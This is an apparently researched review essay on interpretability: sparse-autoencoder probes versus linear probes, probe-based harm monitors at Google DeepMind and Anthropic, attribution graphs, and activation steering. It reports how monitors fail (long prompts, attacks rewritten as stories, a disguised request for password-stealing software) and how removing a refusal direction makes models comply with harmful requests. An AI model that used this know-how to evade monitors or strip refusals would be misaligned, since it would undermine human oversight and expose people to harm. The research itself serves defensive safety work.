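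Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to be most useful in harder conditions, but they found no meaningful gain there either. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half the labels. On eight datasets with a distribution shift, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One feature seemed to represent a concept because it detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

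An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes when it pooled each feature over the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled features the same way, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the raw activations a better pooling method too, an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, calls the results "substantially more negative" than those the researchers had posted a few months before. The researchers also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs had lower reconstruction error, but probing performance showed only a slight upward trend, which was not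 statistically significant.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in March 2025 on a single task that it cared more about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Some of the 4,046 training examples contained jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse), and some had harmful wording in a harmless task, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. They tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

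The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the shifted test set. A probe on the best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the shifted data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, the AUC on shifted data fell by about 0.04 to 0.05.

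SAEs did contribute to the linear probe's success. While inspecting SAE features, Smith and colleagues noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They removed this and other such clues before the final comparison, which helped the linear probe as well. They thought they might never have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in one of their datasets by inspecting SAE features. But they then showed that they could have found it with a linear probe, by running one over 2.8 million tokens of text and reading what it responded to most.

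After this study, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It did not consider the probing results sufficient reason on their own, and also cited other groups' poor results when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploration, but speculated that the field was "over-invested" in them. This seems a fair reading, though on a test where the linear probe scores 0.999, another method can hardly do better.

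A later study found a case where SAEs did perform better. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by Nam Nguyen and colleagues, describes a system for detecting names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, the researchers had to train the probes on synthetic messages and hope they would work on real ones. The probes read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that runs alongside the main one. SAE probes lost much less performance on real messages than probes on raw activations did. They also beat attention probes, and Rakuten deployed them.

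The main exception was English-only data, where SAE probes did not outperform probes on raw activations. Nguyen and colleagues offer several possible explanations for their result: Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese, the shift from synthetic to real messages was larger than in earlier studies, labelling single tokens differs from labelling whole prompts, and their smaller dictionary may have generalised better. Neither probe used a linear classifier. The SAE probe used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the raw-activation probe used another tree-based method. A smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probe on one measure of recall and beat it on another. Goodfire was also evaluating its own system, so an independent replication would help. The study shows that SAEs can help with some distribution shifts, but it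 gives practitioners little basis for predicting which ones.

### Monitoring deployed models

A company can have a second language model check each request for harm, but this may double the cost of serving the request if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe is cheaper because it reuses activations that the first model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's results from using probes to detect requests to carry out cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes in the table on short prompts and conversations, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to detect attacks.

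| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten by Gemini missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest token only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
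| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens. If ten harmful tokens score 5 each and 990 harmless ones score −1, the average is (50 − 990)/1000 = −0.94, so the probe classes the whole prompt as harmless. The third probe takes the highest score instead, which catches the attack. But in a prompt of nearly a million tokens, some harmless token will often score highly too, so this probe flags 44% of harmless long prompts. The fourth probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected, takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it required 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

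The 99% failure rate and the AUC of 0.999 that the same team had reported ten months earlier differ partly because they measure different things. AUC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, while a monitor needs one fixed threshold, and averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt can push every attack below that threshold. The team had also left jailbreaks with many tokens out of the earlier study because they slowed the experiments down, so it never tested the shift that later caused the most problems.

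Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. The selected probe's weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.2% for the averaged linear probe. The selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. A cascade, in which the probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Flash, had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges for the two errors overlap. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Determined attackers remain a problem, since the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as innocent-looking stories.

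Anthropic's probe is linear, but it reads all the model's layers together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built it to stop Claude from giving help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and describe it in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The probe scores the exchange as Claude writes, but each training label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. They therefore averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and gave most weight to the positions where the probe's harm scores were highest, so that training would not penalize the probe for giving a harmless opening a low score. They estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

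In the full system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The system then combines the two scores. Anthropic ran it on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 to measure what it would have blocked. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to Haiku, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. An earlier two-stage system without a probe flagged slightly less, 0.036%, but needed about eight times as much computation. In roughly 1,700 hours of trying to break the new system, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

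These experiments also show that combining tools can help. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. They also did better than Haiku paired with a second language-model classifier, which costs more to run. The probe's errors overlapped less with Haiku's than the second language model's did, which probably explains the gain. The researchers used the test data to choose how to weight the two classifiers, but equal weights worked nearly as well. Because the Haiku classifier reads only text, this is evidence that white-box tools combine with black-box tools, not that interpretability tools combine with one another.

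### What later tools added

The probes of 2026 differ a good deal from those of 2016, and much of the improvement can be traced from paper to paper. Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the attention probe as a fair baseline for SAEs. Kramár and colleagues, who include two researchers from that study, adopted it and combined it with a method of averaging over windows that another group had published in 2025. They also used an attention probe as the starting point for AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and improve programs. AlphaEvolve produced a variant with an error of 2.5%, statistically indistinguishable from that of their hand-designed probe. In this case probes built on earlier probes, and SAEs contributed mainly by prompting researchers to develop a better baseline.

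Researchers also use probes in work on SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fits logistic regressions to 1, 20 or 100 SAE features to see how well the features separate classes of text, and compares the results with probes on the full activation. *PrivacyScalpel* (2025) trains a probe at each layer to detect email addresses, chooses the layer where the information is clearest, and alters SAE features there to stop the model from leaking personal data. Probing first means the researchers don't have to try the alteration at every layer.

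Linear probes are still in use largely because they take little compute and are easy to check. Anyone with labelled examples can hold some back and count the probe's errors on them, whereas nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with an SAE's dictionary. Language models have also made labels easier to get. Cunningham and colleagues took theirs from a fine-tuned Claude model, and Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on messages that a language model had written. Neither approach helps when nobody knows the right label, as when a capable model may be deceiving its users in ways that researchers can't verify.

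Linear probes are still in use partly because SAEs have so far added little to the detection of concepts that people can label, apart from cases like Rakuten's. This is only weak evidence that interpretability tools don't build on one another, because detecting labelled concepts strongly favours supervised classifiers. Researchers built SAEs largely to find features that nobody had labelled and to show how a model computes with them, and comparing probes does not test either use.

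## What did attribution graphs inherit from sparse autoencoders?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly to trace how a model computes one feature from others, and attribution graphs are now a leading tool for doing this. Anthropic published its version in March 2025, about a year and a half after the first SAEs for language models. Three further kinds of dictionary led from SAEs to attribution graphs. Each changes part of the SAE's loss function, so it is fairly easy to see what the later tools kept.

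### From one layer to many

The idea behind SAEs comes from neuroscience. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field looked for a set of basic patterns from which they could rebuild natural images using only a few patterns at a time. As Barez and colleagues recount, the results matched the behaviour of cells in the brain's primary visual cortex surprisingly well. An SAE treats a model's activation $h$ in the same way. Its encoder computes a long list of feature activations, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, and its decoder turns them back into an approximation, $\hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. Training minimises

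$$L_{SAE} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. The encoder computes $z$ in one step, whereas older sparse coding methods searched for the best $z$ separately for every input, which would be far too slow for a language model.

The penalty also shrinks the features that should be active. Suppose a feature should have an activation of 10, and $\lambda$ is 2. Training then minimises $(10 - z)^2 + 2z$, which is lowest at $z = 9$, so the SAE underestimates the feature. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes several remedies. TopK drops the penalty, keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Both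 rules act only on the encoder's output, so later dictionaries could adopt them without changing anything else.

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point in the network. To find out how an MLP turned "Dallas" into "Texas", a researcher has to go through the MLP itself, and a single SAE feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by changing what the dictionary has to reconstruct. A transcoder reads the MLP's input $x$ and predicts its output $y$:

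$$L_{TC} = \|y - (W_{dec}z + b_{dec})\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}).$$

Replacing $y$ with $x$ would give the SAE loss. But a transcoder can be used in place of the MLP, which makes it easy to calculate one feature's effect on a later one. Ignoring attention, this effect is the first feature's activation on the current prompt multiplied by a fixed number, the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector.

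A separate transcoder for each layer still produces many duplicates. If a model keeps the information "Texas" in the residual stream for ten layers, ten dictionaries may each contain a feature for it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, therefore proposed a single dictionary for all layers. A crosscoder computes each feature's activation $f_i$ from every layer together and reconstructs every layer from it:

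$$L_{CC} = \sum_\ell \|h^\ell - \hat h^\ell\|^2 + \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \|W^\ell_{dec,i}\|.$$

The penalty now multiplies a feature's activation by the total length of its decoder vectors, so it is larger for features that write strongly to many layers. With one layer and decoder vectors of length 1, the formula reduces to the SAE loss with $\lambda = 1$. In preliminary tests on an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a much lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features. But it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss, at least for large training runs.

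The "layers" can also come from different models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features across checkpoints saved during a model's training. Separate SAEs would not allow this, because nothing makes their features line up. However, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model, which someone comparing two models most wants to understand, tend to be active too often and to respond to several unrelated things.

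The crosscoder note also briefly described a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, then developed into the basis of attribution graphs. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ are the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the prediction for layer $\ell$ and the loss are

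$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}, \qquad L_{CLT} = \sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W^\ell_{dec,i}\|\,a_i^\ell\right).$$

Here $W^\ell_{dec,i}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ into one, and $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off. Because tanh never exceeds 1, a strongly active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty does less to shrink strong activations. The target comes from transcoders, the sharing across layers from crosscoders, and the JumpReLU encoder from SAEs. Anthropic trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

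### How to build an attribution graph

The first step is to replace every MLP with the CLT's predictions and leave the attention modules in place. The result, called the replacement model, can run on any text, but its errors build up from layer to layer. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore build a more accurate version that is valid only for that prompt. They run the original model and save three things:

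- the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position takes from every other;
- the denominators that the normalisation steps divide by;
- the error at each layer, meaning the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's prediction.

They insert all of these as constants. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. This isn't evidence that the two work the same way, because the error terms are defined to make up any difference.

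With attention and normalisation fixed, the features of the local replacement model affect each other linearly. The graph's nodes are the active features at each token position, the tokens' initial vectors, the errors and the likeliest outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether straight along the residual stream or through attention heads. Researchers calculate it by taking gradients backwards through the model with the nonlinear parts held constant. In a normal network such gradients are only an approximation, as the failures of attribution patching showed. Here the edges into a feature add up exactly to its activation before the threshold.

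Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Calling the rescaled matrix $\bar A$, they compute the influence of each node on each other node over paths of every length:

$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \dots = (I - \bar A)^{-1} - I.$$

Pruning an attribution graph keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

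Hundreds of nodes remain, and many are near-duplicates. On a prompt containing the word "Digital", for example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts and capitalisations. If the prompt only requires the word's first letter, these differences don't matter, so a researcher combines the features by hand into a "supernode". Researchers then test the graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output respond as the graph implies.

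### A small graph with invented numbers

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The table below follows the main connections reported in the paper, but all the numbers are invented. Each name stands for a group of features. The "Dallas" group has an activation of 4 and the "capital" group an activation of 5.

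| Target | Incoming edges (activation × weight) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | Dallas 4 × 1.5 = 6; error 2 | 8 |
| "Say a capital" | capital 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 |
| "Say Austin" | Texas 8 × 0.5 = 4; say a capital 5 × 0.4 = 2; Dallas 4 × 0.25 = 1; error 1 | 8 |
| Output score for "Austin" | say Austin 8 × 0.75 = 6; Texas 8 × 0.25 = 2; say a capital 5 × 0.4 = 2 | 10 |

"Texas" supplies 2 of the 10 units of output directly, a share of 0.2. It also supplies half the input to "say Austin", which has a share of 0.6, so the total influence of "Texas" is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. For "Dallas", the route through "Texas" contributes 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and the direct route to "say Austin" contributes 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075. In this invented case, the model mostly works out the state first but also has a weaker direct association between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the real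 graph.

The errors have an influence of 0.6 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.2, so one fifth of the output's origins are unexplained. Anthropic calls the explained share, here 0.8, the replacement score.

The graph also predicts what happens if a researcher sets "Texas" to zero. "Say Austin" falls from 8 to 4 and contributes 3 instead of 6 to the output. The output also loses the 2 units that came directly from "Texas", so the score falls from 10 to 5. "Say a capital" should not change.

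The real experiments had similar results. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers chose the feature groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

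Such tests are easier to pass than they look. The researchers hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer to avoid counting a CLT feature's effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the direct effects up to that layer therefore agree with the graph automatically. Only the later knock-on effects and the output really test the graph. The researchers also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its activation before the output changed much, and they suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely.

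Changes in the output can also look more orderly than they are. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

### How much the graphs explain

Anthropic tested the full replacement model, without error terms, on its 18-layer research model. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. To leave out trivial predictions, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original was correct but less than 80% confident, so the figure does not describe ordinary text. Barez and colleagues add that the test covered one small model and short passages similar to the CLT's training data. They think researchers should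 check the match again for any other model or task.

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the research model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active features. Some of the difference may come from the models and the training settings, but the larger error means that the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku left out more of the model's computation.

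Graph influence predicts an intervention's nearby effects fairly well. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effect on later features and the influence in the graph. In a broader test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of around 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but they diverged considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful on this test. A lower reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that the CLT computes its answer the way the model does.

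Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is probably the most useful figure for deciding whether to use the method, but it is also the least rigorous, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged their own satisfaction. They say that their published examples are successes and that even these reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate also doesn't show how often a simpler method would have given the same insight.

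Ameisen and colleagues also compared graphs built from CLTs, from separate transcoders for each layer, and from the model's own neurons. CLTs scored best on their measures of reconstruction and interpretability, and both kinds of transcoder scored well above neurons. In one example graph, the replacement score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with separate transcoders. In another, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 without one.

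Shorter paths are easier to read but can misrepresent the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of "Copenhagen" features that activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) moved all the "Copenhagen" features to the first layer, and the reinforcement disappeared from the graph. If the original model does use that reinforcement, the simpler graph is wrong to leave it out. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two types at equal training compute, CLTs were better on some measures and about the same on others.

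Other groups have since obtained similar scores on small open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with CLTs that account for 70% to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs.

The evidence on whether transcoders are better dictionaries than SAEs is modest. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. Barez and colleagues cite a later comparison by Paulo and colleagues that favours transcoders for MLP outputs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has remarked that the two have similar strengths and weaknesses, as one would expect, since their loss functions differ only in their target. Transcoders are clearly better for tracing computation through an MLP, but an SAE is often enough for studying the residual stream.

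### What carried over, and which faults came with it

Most of the parts of an attribution graph have a known origin.

| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A large dictionary with few active entries | Sparse coding in the 1990s, through SAEs |
| JumpReLU encoder | SAEs |
| Labels and example texts for features | Work on neurons and SAEs |
| Predicting an MLP's output from its input; the basic edge calculation | Transcoders |
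| Fixed attention patterns | Earlier studies of transformers, then transcoders |
| Features shared across layers | Crosscoders |

Ameisen and colleagues credit this earlier work and call their way of building a graph "essentially the same" as that of Dunefsky and colleagues. They added cross-layer features, error nodes, pruning by influence over the whole graph and an interactive display. Lindsey and colleagues rank the display among their most important contributions because they found the raw graphs not particularly useful on their own.

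This is inheritance in the strict sense, since the same equations recur and the researchers say where they got them. The graphs do not quite depend on the dictionaries, since a graph can use ordinary neurons as nodes with the later steps unchanged, as Ameisen and colleagues note. But their comparison with neurons shows that the dictionaries made the graphs better. This improvement is stronger evidence of building on earlier work than a list of borrowed parts is. The graphs also let researchers study interactions among features, whereas a new SAE design mostly refines the list of features.

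Feature labelling changed least. To label a feature, Anthropic's researchers looked at texts on which it was active and the output tokens it promoted, using displays similar to those from their SAE work. A language model sometimes proposed a first label, but the researchers generally found human labels more reliable.

Human labels were often wrong too. For addition, the researchers could check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on example texts alone. For instance, they had thought one feature meant that the answer ends in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Few topics allow such a complete check, so similar mistakes in a graph about refusals would be much harder to notice.

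Attribution graphs also inherited the dictionaries' faults. Whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct is missing from its features. In an attribution graph, the missing part appears as error nodes. These show how much is missing and feed into other nodes, but they have no inputs of their own, so researchers can't trace them back any further. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that the user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so researchers couldn't tell from the graph where the refusal came from.

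Some dictionary features are dead, meaning they almost never activate. Barez and colleagues report that dead features can make up 10% to 50% of a poorly tuned SAE. They trace the problem partly to unlucky starting weights and too strong a penalty early in training. Neither cause is specific to SAEs, so transcoders can have dead features too. Researchers can restart dead features on examples that the dictionary reconstructs badly, or increase the penalty gradually.

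As a dictionary grows, it also tends to split general features into specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Individual features were active on fewer of the prompts as the CLT got larger. A related fault is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" because a feature for that word is active instead. Grouping features into supernodes by hand is largely a repair for these faults. It takes a lot of work and makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, since each may activate different features in the group.

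Dictionaries also vary between training runs. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear when researchers retrain it with a different random seed, although broader groups of related features may be more stable. If CLTs behave similarly, a graph's individual nodes depend partly on chance, though its supernodes may not. Building the same graph from several CLTs would test this, but training them would take a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one CLT for a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip.

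Holding the attention patterns constant causes a different kind of failure. Small transformers complete the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with attention heads that look for an earlier "Aunt" and copy the word after it. Researchers had already found this mechanism with older circuit methods. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and that the model repeated it, because the method holds constant where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this case might count as a regression. The same happens with multiple-choice questions, where the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B and not to the reason that option is correct.

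Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and the names of famous people suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to know why those features were off. The researcher can find them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the fictional "Michael Batkin", but only if they already suspect where to look.

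Anthropic's longer-term aim is a single wiring diagram that holds for all prompts. The fixed weights between features seem to provide one, but many of the largest connect features that were never active together in the researchers' data, and so probably have no effect. When Ameisen and colleagues restricted the diagram to features active on addition problems, most connections made sense, but for most other subjects they still found the connections hard to understand.

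### Newer graphs, and models built to be readable

Later researchers have reused the procedure but replaced some of its parts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps the error terms, the fixed attention and the pruning but builds its graphs from separate transcoders for each layer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate the grouping of features, after Ameisen and colleagues found that no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. It compares interventions on each labelled group with interventions on the same number of random features, spread over the layers in the same way. This control can show whether a group's meaning matters or whether disturbing that many features would have the same effect.

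*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators. It applies one transcoder recipe almost unchanged to several of them, which suggests that the approach is not tied to text. But the same penalty strength produced dictionaries with very different sparsity. In the part of the network that processes the image, between 137 and 584 features were active per token in FLUX.1 dev, compared with 867 to 2,986 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Feature activations in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are about ten times smaller, so the penalty has less effect on them. Getting equally sparse features would require retuning the recipe for each model.

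Other researchers have started to change the model instead of the dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model around a fixed SAE. The model's activations become sparse combinations of the SAE's features, and the model mostly keeps its performance. A 2026 method trains the model and the SAE together and forces the feature directions to be perpendicular. Each activation then has only one possible description in terms of the features, which addresses the cause of the variation between training runs. These methods still need a dictionary, and their findings apply to the altered model.

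Leo Gao, who had earlier led OpenAI's work on TopK SAEs, and his colleagues dropped the dictionary from their main method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained new language models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others, and then pruned each model to the part responsible for a simple task. The remaining neurons often corresponded to natural concepts, and the researchers could follow the connections between them directly. The method keeps the SAE's emphasis on sparsity but applies it to the model's weights, which avoids reconstruction errors because the circuit is part of the model itself. At a given size, sparser models are easier to understand but perform worse, and the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their attempts to use sparse models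 to explain existing dense models were still preliminary, so attribution graphs remain more practical for a model like Claude.

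## Did steering methods improve by building on each other?

Researchers test an attribution graph by changing features while the model runs. Steering makes the same kind of change in order to control the model. A researcher takes a vector $v$ that represents some behaviour and adds a multiple of it to the activation $h$ at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the behaviour. The model's weights stay the same. Most steering methods since 2023 use this operation or a close variant. They differ mainly in how they find the vector, where they apply it, and how strongly, so it is fairly easy to see what each method changed.

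### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Early steering vectors took a lot of work to find. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues ran a separate gradient search for each one. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search with activation addition, which runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and uses the difference between their activations as the steering vector. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

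Steering made the text less fluent. On OPT, a language model from Meta, activation addition lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. On the newer Llama 3, both changes were much smaller.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) addressed a different weakness, which is that two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, observed that activation addition did not work consistently for different behaviours or prompts. They averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question $p$ with two different answer letters, $c_+$ for the behaviour and $c_-$ for its opposite. If $a_\ell$ is the activation at the answer letter in layer $\ell$ and $D$ is the set of questions, the vector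 is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,c_+,c_-)\in D} \big[a_\ell(p,c_+) - a_\ell(p,c_-)\big].$$

CAA builds directly on the earlier method, because it keeps the subtraction and the addition, and Turner worked on both papers. A later study, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), applies CAA with few changes to three sizes of Llama 2.

CAA also provides some evidence that steering can add to the effect of prompting. One of the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues tested was corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes from developers. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. The vector alone raised this to 0.83, a system prompt alone to 0.79, and both together to 0.93. Using both worked better than using either alone for five of the seven behaviours. For sycophancy, adding the vector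 lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60. However, each result comes from 50 questions and one steering strength, so a stronger vector might have done as well without the prompt.

Other methods from this period built less clearly on earlier ones. Li and colleagues developed inference-time intervention independently of activation addition, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. An attention module has several heads that work in parallel. Li and colleagues used linear probes to find the heads that best separate true statements from false ones, then shifted only those heads' activations along the line between the true and false averages. Panickssery and colleagues also used a difference of averages but did not search for heads. Representation engineering, from Zou and colleagues, followed activation addition and offered several ways to find directions for concepts such as honesty. One takes the differences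 between many pairs of activations and finds the direction along which those differences vary most.

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) makes a smaller change. It averages the activations on texts with a property and subtracts the average over a sample of training text. This helps when the property has no obvious opposite.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues applied the difference of averages to harmful and harmless requests and found a single direction that largely controls refusal in chat models. When they removed it from the activations, the models complied with harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Removal takes away however much of the direction each activation contains, rather than subtracting a fixed vector.

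### One vector for detecting and steering

Suppose activations have two dimensions. Two flattering replies have activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two plain replies have (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the difference of means is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives $w = (0.6, 0.8)$.

The dot product with $w$ scores an activation for flattery. The flattering replies score 5.8 and 7 and the plain ones 0.8 and 2, so a threshold of 3.9, halfway between the class averages, separates them. A new activation at (2, 2) scores 2.8 and so counts as plain. Adding $5w = (3, 4)$ moves it to (5, 6), which scores 7.8. Because $w$ has length 1, adding $\alpha w$ raises the score by $\alpha$.

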